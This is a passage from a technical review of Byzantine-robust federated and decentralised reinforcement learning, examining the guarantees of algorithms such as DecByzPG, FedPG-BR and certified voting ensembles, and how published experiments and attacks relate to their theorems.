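The proofs in the earlier sections assume that the server applies the aggregation rule correctly and sends every agent the same parameters. In Fan and colleagues' FedPG-BR and in ByzPG, the server also samples its own trajectories, which attackers cannot falsify. It also makes the random choices, such as when ByzPG collects large batches and which round's policy ByzPG returns.

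### How honest agents drift apart

Without a trusted server, each agent can send its update to all the others and apply a robust rule to the updates it receives. An attacker can then send different vectors to different agents. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) contrasts this with a weaker broadcast model, in which an attacker must send the same values to all its neighbours.

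In the earlier example, seven honest agents send values from 0.6 to 1.4. If the three attackers send −10 to one honest agent and +10 to another, the first agent's trimmed mean is 0.825 and the second's is 1.175. With a step size of 0.1, the two agents' parameters are 0.035 apart after one round and 3.5 apart after 100 such rounds. In the two-action problem, a gap of 3.5 is the difference between choosing the rewarded action half the time and 97 per cent of the time.

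Without a trusted server, the honest agents compute gradients for different policies. Larger batches no longer bring their updates close together, so attackers can hide larger errors among them.

### How DecByzPG works

Each round of Jordan and Fan's algorithm has four steps:

1. A shared random choice determines whether the agents use large batches of B trajectories, with probability q, or small ones.
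2. Each agent samples trajectories with its own parameters and, as in ByzPG, either estimates the gradient afresh (large batch) or corrects its previous estimate (small batch).
3. The agents exchange estimates. Each applies a robust rule to those it receives and takes a step.
4. The agents exchange their new parameters several times and average them in a way that pulls honest agents together.

Each agent uses its last change in parameters, divided by the step size, as its previous estimate. That change includes the effect of step 4, so the correction starts from the update the agent actually made.

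Step 4 is a form of Byzantine agreement, in which honest agents reach nearly the same result even if attackers tell them different things. Jordan and Fan use minimum-diameter averaging. In each broadcast, every agent sends its parameters to all the others, then replaces its own with the average of the N − f vectors that are closest together. The proof requires the largest distance between honest agents' parameters to halve with every broadcast, and the average of those parameters to move by no more than a constant times the original largest distance. Attackers can therefore shift the parameters that the honest agents agree on, but only slightly if those agents' parameters were already close together.

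### Why the limit falls to one quarter

A counting argument shows where this limit comes from. Let D be the largest distance between two honest agents' parameters. The vectors that an agent selects are at most D apart, because the honest vectors themselves form a group that it could have selected. The groups that two honest agents select have at least N − 3f honest vectors in common, so they differ in at most 2f places. One can pair up the differing vectors so that at most f pairs contain an attacker's vector. These pairs are at most 2D apart, and the others at most D. After averaging, the distance between the two agents is therefore at most

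3f/(N − f) · D

This is smaller than D only if f < N/4.

With 13 agents and three attackers, the factor is 0.9, so it takes seven broadcasts to guarantee that the distance halves. Jordan and Fan's claim that one broadcast is enough does not hold here. If five honest agents have parameters near 0 and five near 1, the attackers can lead one agent to an average of about 0.2 and another to about 0.8. Extra broadcasts solve this problem but require more communication.

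Minimum-diameter averaging is too slow for large federations, so Jordan and Fan also describe a faster version that averages the N − f vectors nearest to the agent's own. The same argument gives this version a factor of 4f/(N − f), which lowers the limit to one fifth.

Other agreement methods might tolerate more than a quarter of agents being attackers, but none can tolerate a third unless agents can prove what they were told, for example with digital signatures. Suppose there are three agents. Agent A holds 0, agent B holds 1, and the third is an attacker that tells A its own value is 0 and tells B its own value is 1. Each honest agent has to keep its value in case the other is the attacker, so the two never get any closer.

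### Random choices that attackers can predict

All honest agents must use large batches in the same rounds and return the policy from the same round. Distributed protocols can make these choices fairly, but Jordan and Fan suggest a simpler practical solution, in which every agent runs the same pseudorandom generator with a seed derived from the initial parameters.

The attackers know this seed too, so they can compute every choice it determines before training begins. This undermines the theorem, which covers a policy from a randomly chosen round. Suppose the attackers can spoil the policy in 100 of 10,000 rounds. This has little effect on the average round, but attackers who know which round's policy the agents will return can make sure it is one of the 100. The agents could prevent this by choosing the round with a distributed protocol after training. They would also need to choose each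 round's batch size only when that round begins.

### What the theorem guarantees

With k agreement broadcasts per round, the bound is

E‖∇J‖² ≤ 4Φ₀/(ηT) + (C′σ²/B)·(α + 1/N) + O(2⁻ᵏ)

where Φ₀ again combines the starting optimality gap with the error of the first gradient estimate. Except for the last term, this has the same form as ByzPG's bound. However, DecByzPG has to take smaller steps, of order 1/√(α/q² + 1/(qN)) at most. Each agent then needs a number of trajectories of order

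(α^(3/2) + √α/N)/ε⁴ + (√α/√N + 1/N)/ε³

The second part is ByzPG's published requirement. Every agent samples in small-batch rounds, so the earlier objection to ByzPG's division by N does not apply here.

The first part comes from removing the server. Attackers can bias both the combined small-batch corrections and the agreement step in every round. If they always push in the same direction, the bias keeps growing until the next large batch, about 1/q rounds later, whereas noise from honest agents partly cancels out.

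With 13 agents, three attackers and ε = 0.01, each agent needs about 15 times as many trajectories as it would alone, ignoring constants. Under the published bound for ByzPG, it would need about a fifth as many as it would alone. With one attacker and the same ε, joining reduces the number of trajectories an agent needs only if there are at least 36 agents. Jordan and Fan acknowledge that for a fixed attacker fraction, the requirement is of order 1/ε⁴, the same as for plain policy gradient with one agent.

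The guarantee may also leave out a few honest agents, because an honest agent's aggregated update may occasionally be far from the average. It covers a fraction 1 − ᾱ of all agents, where ᾱ is slightly larger than α but still below one quarter. The proof limits the number of excluded honest agents with a Chernoff bound, which assumes that each agent's update is far off independently of the others. But all agents aggregate the same honest updates, so many of them can be far off at once.

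Rules such as the trimmed mean avoid this problem because their error bounds hold for every set of inputs, so a single bound covers every honest agent's output.

Jordan and Fan also assume that attackers cannot alter the parameters that DecByzPG agents store from one round to the next, even on the agents they control. This assumption is needed because the attackers may control different agents in each round, and an agent that becomes honest again needs correct stored parameters.

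### Communication and experiments

The number of broadcasts per round grows with the logarithm of N·B or of 1/ε, whichever is larger, but each broadcast requires about N² messages. With batches of 3,000, 13 agents need 16 broadcasts, which send about 2,500 parameter vectors per round, and 100 agents need 19 broadcasts, which send about 190,000. A server would exchange at most two vectors with each agent per round.

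Jordan and Fan tested DecByzPG on CartPole and LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, with ten runs per setting. Without attackers, learning sped up as the number of agents rose from one to five to 13. They then made three of the 13 agents Byzantine, the most the theorem allows. The attackers took random actions, sent large random noise instead of gradients, or chose gradients that brought the plain average close to zero.

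DecByzPG learned almost as fast under all three attacks as a version with plain averaging did without attackers. It also learned faster than one agent alone, which the theorem does not guarantee. On CartPole, random actions hardly affected plain averaging, but the other two attacks were highly effective against it. On LunarLander, even random actions made plain averaging fail.

None of these attacks was designed to send different messages to different agents, so the experiments do not directly test the problem the agreement step is meant to solve.

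Another decentralised method, BR-DeFedRL, which *FedRLHF* (2024) cites, claims Byzantine robustness with fast convergence and efficient communication.

### Networks where agents talk only to their neighbours

DecByzPG requires every agent to communicate with every other agent. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study sparse networks, as do *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) and *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their guarantees differ in both the attackers they allow and what they prove:

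| Work | What agents learn | Attackers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | value of a fixed policy | a minority of each agent's neighbours | finite-time rate, permanent error |
| *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* | values and policies | at most f agents | in the limit, permanent error |
| *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | values and policies | at most F corrupted messages per step | in the limit, no error from attacks |

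In all three, the agents act in one shared environment instead of separate copies. Each agent has a private reward, and the agents try to learn about the average reward. An attacker in a shared environment can also do harm through its actions. Sun and Wang (2026) point out in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* that filtering messages cannot undo that harm.

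### Trimming the neighbours' values

In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, each agent estimates values as a linear function of known features. At every step, it takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean of its neighbours' parameters, always including its own, and adds a temporal-difference update based on its own reward. The number of values it trims from each end must be at least the number of attackers among its neighbours and less than a third of the number of honest neighbours. Attackers must therefore make up less than a quarter of every honest agent's neighbours, so an agent needs at least five neighbours to tolerate one attacker.

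Any false value that survives trimming lies between two honest values, so it equals a weighted average of them. The agents therefore learn as if they had received only honest values, but attackers can influence how much weight each honest agent gets.

This works only if information keeps spreading despite the trimming. Suppose we remove all attackers, and then remove from each honest agent as many incoming links as the number of values it trims from one end. At least one agent must still be able to reach all the others, whichever links we remove. Two groups fail this test if every agent has only one link to the other group and trims one value from each end, because the trimming may always discard the other group's values, however well connected each group is internally.

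With suitable step sizes, the squared error after T steps shrinks as (log T)/T, except for a constant part that never shrinks. Wu and colleagues therefore had a finite-time rate six years before Maity and Mitra wrote that earlier robust multi-agent methods had only asymptotic guarantees.

The permanent error arises because uneven weights give some agents' rewards too much influence. Its bound is proportional to the variance of rewards among honest agents and to h/s − 1, where h is the number of honest agents and s is the smallest number of values that any of them averages after trimming. If 100 honest agents and ten attackers are all connected, and each agent trims ten values from each end, s is 90 and the factor is 0.11. If each of the 100 honest agents instead has ten honest neighbours and two attackers, and trims two values from each end, s is 9 and the factor is 10.1. The error disappears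 if all agents receive the same reward.

The algorithm also has a setting w between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly an update affects the values of earlier states. For γ = 0.9, raising w from 0 to 1 makes the bound on the permanent error 100 times larger but the bound on the error from linear approximation 10 times smaller. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a small w when rewards differ greatly or the network is sparse.

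### Learning a policy on a sparse network

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* requires the network to be (2f+1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. If the agents are split into two halves, no agent has more than about N/2 neighbours in the other half, so the condition again requires f < N/4, even when every agent is connected to every other.

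This condition is hard to check. A direct search has to compare about 790,000 pairs of groups for 13 agents and more than 10²³ for 50. The proof also assumes that attackers change their policies more slowly than honest agents update their value estimates, although the experiments drop this assumption.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a condition that takes only polynomial time to check. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which pass them on to theirs. An agent can therefore receive several copies of another agent's parameters, one directly if the two are neighbours and one through each neighbour they share. If there are r such routes and attackers corrupt at most F messages in the whole network per step, the agent accepts the parameters when it receives at least r − F identical copies.

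In a fully connected network of 13 agents, any two agents have 12 routes between them. If F = 5, at least seven correct copies of a message arrive, and at most five copies of any false message can arrive. In general, r must be greater than 2F, and the pairs of agents with at least r routes must connect the whole network. Every other pair must have at most r − 2F − 1 routes, so that attackers cannot make one agent accept a message while the other rejects the reply.

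Under these conditions, and with linear value and reward estimates, the parameters converge with probability 1 to the same limits as without an attack. The theorem gives no convergence rate and assumes that every agent follows the algorithm. A Byzantine agent that sends the same false parameters to all its neighbours would pass the check, because all the copies would match.

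## What does a certificate for single actions prove?

Some guarantees concern the actions of the trained policy rather than where training ends. Fang and colleagues prove such a guarantee, often called a certificate, for their defence. If there are few enough attackers, they cannot change the action the trained system takes in a particular state. The certificate needs almost no assumptions, but it implies nothing about convergence or return. In the default setting of their experiments, it covers at most two attackers, although the experiments had nine.

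### Training several policies and letting them vote

The server divides the agents into m groups using a fixed hash function that turns each agent's ID into a group number. (Here m is the number of groups, not a visit probability.) Each group trains its own policy with any aggregation rule and shares no updates with the other groups. After training, the system keeps all m policies, and each proposes an action in every state. If the actions are discrete, the system takes the one with the most votes and breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered action. If they are continuous, it takes the geometric median of the proposals.

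The idea comes from supervised learning. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), many random samples of the participants each train a classifier, and the classifiers vote on a label. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version that divides the participants into separate groups. It assigns them by user ID because nobody can change an ID after registration, so each attacker can affect only one group.

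Unlike the theorems for FedPG-BR and ByzPG, this protection depends on the corrupted agents staying the same from round to round. An attacker who takes over a different agent in each round could corrupt all five groups in five rounds, so f has to count every agent that is ever corrupted.

### Why a few attackers cannot change the vote

Suppose that all agents are honest, and let v(x) and v(y) be the numbers of votes for the most popular action x and the runner-up y in some state. Theorem 1 guarantees that the system still chooses x under attack if

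f ≤ (v(x) − v(y))/2

If y has the lower number and therefore wins ties, one must first subtract 1 from the margin.

The f attackers belong to at most f groups. Every other group trains as it would have without them, so its vote stays the same. In the worst case, each affected group switches its vote from x to y. Action x then loses at most f votes and no other action gains more than f, so x still wins if its lead was more than 2f. A lead of exactly 2f may become a tie, which x wins if it has the lower number.

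Cao and colleagues prove the same result for labels. They fix the seed of an unaffected group's random number generator so that the group learns the same model with or without attackers in other groups. Reinforcement learning agents also face random environments, which a seed can control only in a simulator. Outside one, the theorem compares the actual run with a hypothetical run in which the unaffected groups get the same random outcomes. This comparison makes sense because the groups never influence one another.

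The vote margin in the theorem comes from a run without attackers, which nobody observes, but the same argument applies to the observed margin. The observed votes differ from the unattacked ones in at most f groups, so if the observed margin is more than 2f, the same action would have won without the attack. Given a known limit of two attackers, a server can therefore certify the action after a 5–0 vote, but not after a 4–1 vote, because the unattacked vote might have been 2–3.

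### Nine attackers among 30 agents

By default, Fang and colleagues split 30 agents, nine of them attackers, into five groups. A unanimous vote has a margin of 5 and certifies the action against up to two attackers, so no vote among five groups can certify it against all nine. A 4–1 vote certifies it against one attacker, and a 3–2 vote against none.

Certifying an action against nine attackers requires a margin of at least 18, and therefore at least 18 groups, which would average fewer than two agents each. Even if the groups could overlap and the server trained a policy for every one of the 593,775 possible groups of six, Cao and colleagues' theorem for overlapping groups would still certify an action against at most two attackers, because with three, just over half of the groups would contain at least one attacker.

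In general, the number of groups must be at least 2f, so the average group can have at most 1/(2α) agents, however large the federation is. If a tenth of the agents are attackers, the limit is five. Cao and colleagues used 500 groups of about two participants each in one image classification experiment, with 100 attackers among 1,000 participants. At least 81 per cent of the test images were guaranteed to get the correct label, whatever the attackers did. However, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median are not defined for groups of two. With more groups, the certificate can cover more attackers, but each model learns from fewer participants and becomes less accurate.

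According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), this drawback may be unavoidable for classifiers. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples, a vote among models trained on separate parts of a larger dataset of N examples tolerates on the order of N/n poisoned examples. The conjecture implies that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The bounds in the earlier sections allow more cooperation because they limit the noise in honest updates. Ignoring constants, they permit a saving of up to about 1/α², which is 100-fold when α = 0.1. A group of five can save at most a factor of five under linear speedup.

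### Robustness that the theorem does not count

Theorem 1 treats a group as lost if it contains a single attacker. If each group has six agents chosen at random, on average about 91 per cent of groups contain at least one of the nine attackers.

Most of the affected groups still have an honest majority. Only about 24 per cent of groups contain three or more attackers, and in 99.4 per cent of random splits, at least three of the five groups contain fewer than three. If the aggregation rule protects those groups, good policies usually have a majority of the votes. This protection comes from the rule inside each group, which the theorem does not take into account.

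The experiments support this explanation. When the groups used robust rules, Fang and colleagues' ensemble earned about as much reward under every attack they tried as plain averaging earned without an attack. On CartPole, for example, the ensemble with FedPG-BR reached the maximum reward of 500 under the Normalized attack, which reduced a single FedPG-BR policy to about 101. On InvertedPendulum, a balancing task with continuous actions, the ensemble with the trimmed mean reached the maximum of 1,000 when the attackers acted at random.

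The ensemble remained vulnerable with plain averaging inside the groups, although Theorem 1 gives it the same certificate. This is because almost every group contained an attacker, and one attacker is enough to control a plain average.

The results on CartPole were similar with three, five or seven groups, and with 12 attackers among the 30 agents. With 12 attackers, about a third of random splits into five groups of six put three or more attackers in at least three groups. The good result may therefore have depended on a lucky split, or on attacks weaker than the worst case. Hashing also leaves the group sizes to chance. With 30 agents and five groups, about one split in five leaves some group with two agents or fewer.

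An honest majority in every group does not always protect an ensemble. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, tested an ensemble of five groups of six, with exactly two attackers in each group. Their attack caused large losses in most combinations of task and aggregation rule. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which gives no guarantee when all five groups contain attackers.

A stronger theorem could count only the groups in which the aggregation rule fails. But a robust rule limits the error in a group's updates without removing it, so the group's policy still changes. Proving that the group's vote stays the same would require bounding how much its policy changes over all of training, which would probably bring back assumptions about smoothness and noise.

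### The bound for continuous actions

A small change in one group's policy can shift the geometric median slightly, so Theorem 2 limits the size of the change instead of ruling it out. Let w be the largest distance between any group's proposed action and the geometric median of all the proposals when every agent is honest. If f < m/2, the attackers can move the system's action by at most

2w(m − f)/(m − 2f)

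With five groups, this is about 2.7w for one attacker and 6w for two. With three or more attackers, the theorem does not apply.

Suppose the five groups would propose forces of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 without an attack. Their median is 1.0 and w is 0.4. The theorem then limits the change two attackers can cause to 2.4, so the bound permits any force between −1.4 and 3.4, including a push in the wrong direction.

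The true limit is much smaller than 6w. The factor of 6 comes from a lemma in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (Minsker, 2013) that covers very general ways of measuring distance. For Euclidean distance, the lemma gives the smaller factor used in the earlier bound on mixing followed by the geometric median, which lowers the limit to about 1.34w. For a single number, such as the force in this example, the limit is w. The attackers can reach it by corrupting the two groups with the lowest proposals and making them propose enormous forces, which moves the median to 1.4.

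The improved constants do not help if honest groups learn different ways of solving the task. In that case, w may be as large as the range of possible actions, and the bound then permits any action.

### What the certificate does not assume

Neither theorem's proof uses gradients, so the smoothness constant L and the noise bound σ are not needed. Both theorems cover ReLU networks and training methods that have no convergence theorem. Theorem 2, which handles continuous actions, also covers Gaussian policies with unbounded scores. The agents' environments may differ in any way, but groups that learn from different environments will often disagree, which reduces the margins. The server can run the defence without knowing f, but it needs an upper bound on f to interpret the votes.

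The certificate also covers attacks that a bound on the return may not rule out. Suppose attackers train a delivery robot to ignore pedestrians who wear a certain pattern, and the robot meets such a pedestrian once in 100,000 episodes. If each encounter reduces the return by 100, the expected return falls by only 0.001. A policy with this flaw can still have an optimality gap below a guaranteed bound of 0.01. A certificate for the state in which the pedestrian appears would guarantee that the attackers had not changed the robot's action there.

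### From single actions to the return

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the episode and its return are the same as they would have been without the attack, given the same randomness in the environment. But one uncertified action can lead to states that the unattacked system would never have visited. If 1 per cent of the states in a 500-step episode have no certificate, the attackers may have about five opportunities to change the course of the episode.

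*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Like Fang and colleagues, Wu, Li and colleagues train policies on separate parts of the data and let them vote. Their example is the video game Pong, where a wrong move just before the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round. They call such moments bottleneck states because a narrow vote there can decide the outcome.

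To bound the total reward, the algorithm finds which actions could win the vote in each state for a given number of poisoned trajectories. It then follows every possible sequence of these actions and reports the lowest total reward. The search assumes a deterministic environment and can become very large. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, it may have to follow about a million sequences.

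They also try to widen the margins by adding up votes over several recent states. This helped in Freeway, an Atari game where the best action rarely changes between steps, but often did worse than ordinary voting in the other two environments.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defined a certificate that the expected total reward will stay above a stated value with high probability for any limited change to the dataset.

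Both offline methods assume that attackers can change only a limited amount of the data, whereas an attacker in a federation can falsify everything it sends. Voting among groups of agents avoids this problem because each attacker can spoil at most one vote, however much false data it produces. COPA's search could therefore give a lower bound on the return of Fang and colleagues' ensemble in a deterministic simulator, but only for the small numbers of attackers that the vote margins allow.

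The certificate guarantees only that the system acts as it would have without the attackers, and the return may be poor even if they don't change it. For example, if five badly trained policies always push the cart to the left, the pole falls even though every vote is unanimous and certified against two attackers.

A convergence theorem for each group would not close this gap, because a vote among good policies can produce a bad one. Suppose a corridor forks, and both branches lead to a reward. Three policies go left, and each then takes a different safe exit. The other two go right and never learned how to act on the left branch, where both would walk into a pit. The ensemble goes left by three votes to two. There, the pit gets two votes and each safe exit gets one, so the ensemble walks into the pit and earns nothing, even though each policy would earn the full reward on its own.

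### The cost in data

Each policy learns only from the agents in its own group. In Fang and colleagues' CartPole experiments, every agent collected 5,000 trajectories, so a group of six provided 30,000 for its policy, compared with 150,000 for a single policy trained by all 30 agents. On LunarLander, the figures were 60,000 and 300,000.

Splitting the agents into groups doesn't give any agent more work, because each belongs to only one group. But under linear speedup, each agent would have to collect five times as many trajectories for its group's policy to be as accurate as one trained by the whole federation. In the experiments, the ensemble without attackers still earned about as much as plain averaging over all agents. Six agents apparently had enough data for these simple tasks, but six may not be enough when agents need the federation because their own data is scarce.

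The system also has to store all m policies and run each of them at every step. This takes little memory and compute for five small networks, but covering nine attackers would require at least 18 policies.

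## Do the guarantees cover the systems and attacks that have been tested?

FedPG-BR and Res-NHARPG performed well under the attacks their developers tested, but a later attack on the direction of the server's steps made FedPG-BR fail on a simple balancing task. These results neither confirm nor refute the theorems, because every FedPG-BR run breaks at least one condition of its theorem, and at this scale the bounds of both theorems would rule out almost no results even if every condition held.

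### Generic attacks on ten agents

Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR on CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah with ten agents, three of them attackers. They repeated every run with ten random seeds and measured the server's policy over ten episodes after each round. The attackers took random actions, flipped the sign of their gradients or sent random vectors. Under all three attacks, FedPG-BR clearly beat a single agent and did about as well as it did with ten honest agents. Federated versions of two older methods did worse than a single agent, and on CartPole and LunarLander they learned nothing under random actions or sign flipping.

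A distance filter easily catches sign flipping, at least early in training. On HalfCheetah, the server set σ to 0.9 and used batches of about 48, which gives its first filter a radius of about 0.69. A flipped update of −2.5g, where g is the gradient, lies 3.5 times the gradient's length away from the honest updates. Ignoring noise in the honest updates, the filter rejects it when the gradient is longer than about 0.2. When the gradient is shorter, all three false updates pass, the average becomes −0.05g, and learning stalls. The theorem's corruption term describes this kind of error floor, which shrinks with larger batches but not with longer training.

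Two other attacks are designed to pass the filter. In the first, a version of "A Little Is Enough", the attackers shift their updates by 0.18 standard deviations of the honest updates. Three attackers then move a plain average of ten updates by 0.054 standard deviations, much less than the 0.38 by which the average of seven honest updates normally varies. FedPG-BR lost almost no performance. The attack is this weak partly because the federation is small; with nine attackers among 30 agents, the usual formula gives a shift of 0.43 standard deviations.

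In the second attack, the attackers have full knowledge of the filter. They estimate the true gradient and σ from their own data, then send updates that should lie 3σ from the true gradient, the largest distance that Fan and colleagues believe the filter will accept. Under this attack, FedPG-BR performed only marginally worse than with ten honest agents.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems. As printed, the attack adds the same number to every parameter. The CartPole network has 386 parameters, so the shift is about 20 times longer than intended and should fail the filter. Even a shift of the right length would do little harm, because a fixed direction in 386 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most gradients (typically about 87 degrees). The attackers knew how the filter worked but did not try to oppose learning.

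Ganesh and colleagues also used ten agents and three attackers, with the same three generic attacks and five seeds. All six of their aggregation rules solved CartPole within 1,000 trajectories. On InvertedPendulum, only some reached the maximum score of 1,000, but all did better than plain averaging. They named only minimum-diameter averaging as reaching the maximum in every test.

The rules defended less well against random actions than against false gradients. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the indirect effect of random actions, which makes the attackers' updates look less abnormal. Data poisoning can thus be harder to filter than crude model poisoning, although the Byzantine model treats it as a special case.

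Minimum-diameter averaging was also tested on four harder simulated robots, but only against random noise. On a double pendulum, its best policy scored above 9,000, while plain averaging stayed below 500. Attackers who send large random vectors are the easiest to exclude, so these runs mainly show that the method can train on harder tasks.

### An attack on the direction of the step

Fang and colleagues tested stronger attacks with 30 agents, nine of them malicious. Each agent collected 5,000 trajectories in CartPole, 10,000 in LunarLander and 5,000 in InvertedPendulum. Earlier attacks from federated learning, designed to move the aggregate as far as possible, did little damage to FedPG-BR.

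Their own Normalized attack is instead designed to change the direction of the aggregated update as much as possible. Direction matters more than length because a shorter step in the right direction still improves the policy, but a step at more than 90 degrees to the gradient makes it worse.

| Task and rule | Attack | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, FedPG-BR | Normalized, full knowledge | 500 | 101.4 |
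| CartPole, FedPG-BR | Normalized, partial knowledge | 500 | 242.6 |
| LunarLander, coordinate-wise median | Normalized, full knowledge | 219.3 | −33.3 |

Attackers with partial knowledge see only their own updates but still know the server's rule. Of the attacks compared, only the Normalized attack substantially harmed FedPG-BR on all three tasks. The trimmed mean was vulnerable even to data poisoning. On InvertedPendulum, random actions reduced its reward to 152.7 out of 1,000.

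The attack also worked when it started halfway through training. This fits the theory, in which attackers may turn malicious at any time and the corruption terms of aggregation rules without memory do not shrink over the rounds.

In another test, the agents received rewards with added Gaussian noise, and FedPG-BR's reward under attack fell below 100. Fang and colleagues describe this as a test of heterogeneous environments. But if the noise is drawn fresh at every step and averages zero, every agent still has the same expected return. The test then measures the effect of noisier gradients, not the permanent disagreement that different environments cause.

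No theorem rules out these failures for the median or the trimmed mean. FedPG-BR's theorem sets an explicit limit on the error that attackers can cause, so one can check whether the attack caused more error than the theorem allows.

### Does the attack contradict FedPG-BR's theorem?

The attack falls within the theorem's threat model, because nine of 30 agents are fewer than half and the model allows a Byzantine agent to know everything about the system. The problem is with the theorem's other conditions.

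The theorem's two conditions on the accepted failure probability, δ ≤ 1/(5NB) and 2 ln(2N/δ) ≤ B, together imply

10N²B ≤ e^(B/2)

For the CartPole run with N = 30 and B = 16, the left side is 144,000 and the right side is 2,981. No choice of δ satisfies both conditions, so the theorem does not apply to the run in which FedPG-BR fell to 101.4. With 30 agents, the theorem requires a batch size of at least 25.

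Most of Fan and colleagues' own CartPole runs also fail this check, because their batches varied between 12 and 20 trajectories and the minimum for ten agents is 20.

The table extends the check to all the tasks in both papers. The last column gives the theorem's corruption term for α = 0.3 and the largest δ the theorem allows. For the tasks in Fan and colleagues' paper, δ and the corruption term are calculated from the midpoint of each batch range.

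| Test | Agents | Batch | Smallest batch allowed | Largest δ allowed | σ used | Corruption term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, CartPole | 10 | 12–20 | 20 | 0.0013 | 0.06 | mostly not covered |
| Fan and colleagues, LunarLander | 10 | 26–38 | 20 | 0.0006 | 0.07 | 11σ² |
| Fan and colleagues, HalfCheetah | 10 | 46–50 | 20 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | 7.9σ² |
| Fang and colleagues, CartPole | 30 | 16 | 25 | 0.0004 | 0.06 | not covered |
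| Fang and colleagues, LunarLander | 30 | 64 | 25 | 0.0001 | 0.07 | 7.3σ² |
| Fang and colleagues, InvertedPendulum | 30 | 32 | 25 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 14σ² |

Every run in both papers used δ = 0.6, hundreds or thousands of times the theorem's limit, so strictly speaking the theorem covers none of them. A large δ makes the filter tighter, which excludes more false updates but also risks excluding honest ones. In Fang and colleagues' LunarLander runs, the first radius was about 0.053, whereas the largest δ allowed would have made it 0.090.

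In the runs, the server also averaged over 4 to 16 trajectories for each of its small steps, while the theorem assumes one. This difference is probably harmless, because more trajectories only make the correction less noisy.

### What the bound would allow with valid settings

If the LunarLander runs had used a valid δ, the corruption term would be 7.3σ², or about 29σ² with the constant factor from Fan and colleagues' corrected proof. A limit of 7.3σ² on the squared gradient excludes only policies whose gradient is longer than 2.7σ, or 5.4σ with the correction, where σ is the largest possible error of a single-trajectory gradient estimate. In reinforcement learning, these errors are usually larger than the gradient, so the theorem would permit almost any policy.

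Attackers could also reverse some of the server's steps without contradicting the theorem. If the filter works as Fan and colleagues claim, each accepted false update is within 3σ√(V/B) of the true gradient, where V = 2 ln(2N/δ). In the LunarLander example this limit is about 1.9σ, so nine attackers among 30 agents can shift the average by 0.58σ in every round. Noise in the other 21 agents' updates shifts their average by at most about 0.027σ, a twentieth as much. The attackers can reverse the server's step wherever the true gradient is shorter than 0.58σ.

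Lowering the corruption term to 0.1σ² would require each agent to collect about 6,300 trajectories per round, or about 27,000 with the corrected constant. Fang and colleagues' agents collected between 5,000 and 10,000 trajectories over the whole of training.

The optimisation term is no more informative on CartPole. Suppose the batch size is 25, so that the 5,000 trajectories last for 200 rounds. Suppose also that the importance weights have zero variance and that the score function and its derivative never exceed 1, although the latter is false for the ReLU network in these runs. For a starting optimality gap of 300, the optimisation term is then about 3 × 10⁸, while the squared gradient can never exceed about 3 × 10⁷. Even without an attacker, the bound is about ten times the largest possible squared gradient, so it rules nothing out.

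The value of σ is also a problem. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, and Fang and colleagues describe an estimator that multiplies the total reward by the sum of the score functions. For an untrained policy that chooses left or right with equal probability, the score for one of the network's output biases is 0.5 or −0.5 at each step. Over an episode of 20 steps, the sum of these scores has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the estimate for this single parameter has a standard deviation of about 45. Averaging 16 trajectories reduces that to about 11.

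Both papers set σ to 0.06 on CartPole. With unscaled rewards, hardly any two honest updates would lie within 0.12 (2σ) of each other, so the filter would find no candidates. The programs presumably rescaled the returns or gradients. If so, 0.06 may describe typical noise in the rescaled units, but it is unlikely to be the strict limit that the theorem needs.

Finally, the theorem bounds the gradient, not the reward. A CartPole policy that balances the pole for 101 steps may be close to a stationary point. In that case, the attack would have succeeded in practice without violating the guarantee, even if all the theorem's conditions had held.

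The experiments therefore show that FedPG-BR is insecure at these settings, but not whether larger batches would protect it. According to the theorem, the squared error from attackers falls almost in proportion to 1/B. Repeating the Normalized attack with batches of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 could test this. Keeping the number of rounds fixed would prevent larger batches from shortening training, but 300 rounds with the largest batches would require about 300,000 trajectories per agent.

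### Res-NHARPG and its own tests

Res-NHARPG's theorem bounds the optimality gap, so the bound could in principle be compared directly with the rewards. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are at most 1 and the largest score is 1, so that no return exceeds 100. Suppose also that the smallest Fisher eigenvalue is 1, which is far more favourable than any network allows, and that the noise constant C₁ is only 10,000, the limit on a single gradient estimate. With minimum-diameter averaging, ten agents and three attackers, the corruption term is about 36,000 after 1,000 rounds. It would take more than 300 million rounds to fall below 100, and until then the guarantee rules out no possible result.

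In the experiment, the method solved CartPole within 1,000 trajectories. The design identified by the theorem works, but the theorem's constants cannot explain why training succeeds so quickly. Neural softmax policies also violate the Fisher condition, so the theorem does not cover the networks usually used for this task.

Neither paper tests Res-NHARPG against the Normalized attack, and the outcome is hard to predict. Res-NHARPG normalises the length of every step, which does not protect against an attack on direction. Its running averages should help, because they bring the honest estimates closer together and force attackers to stay closer to those estimates.

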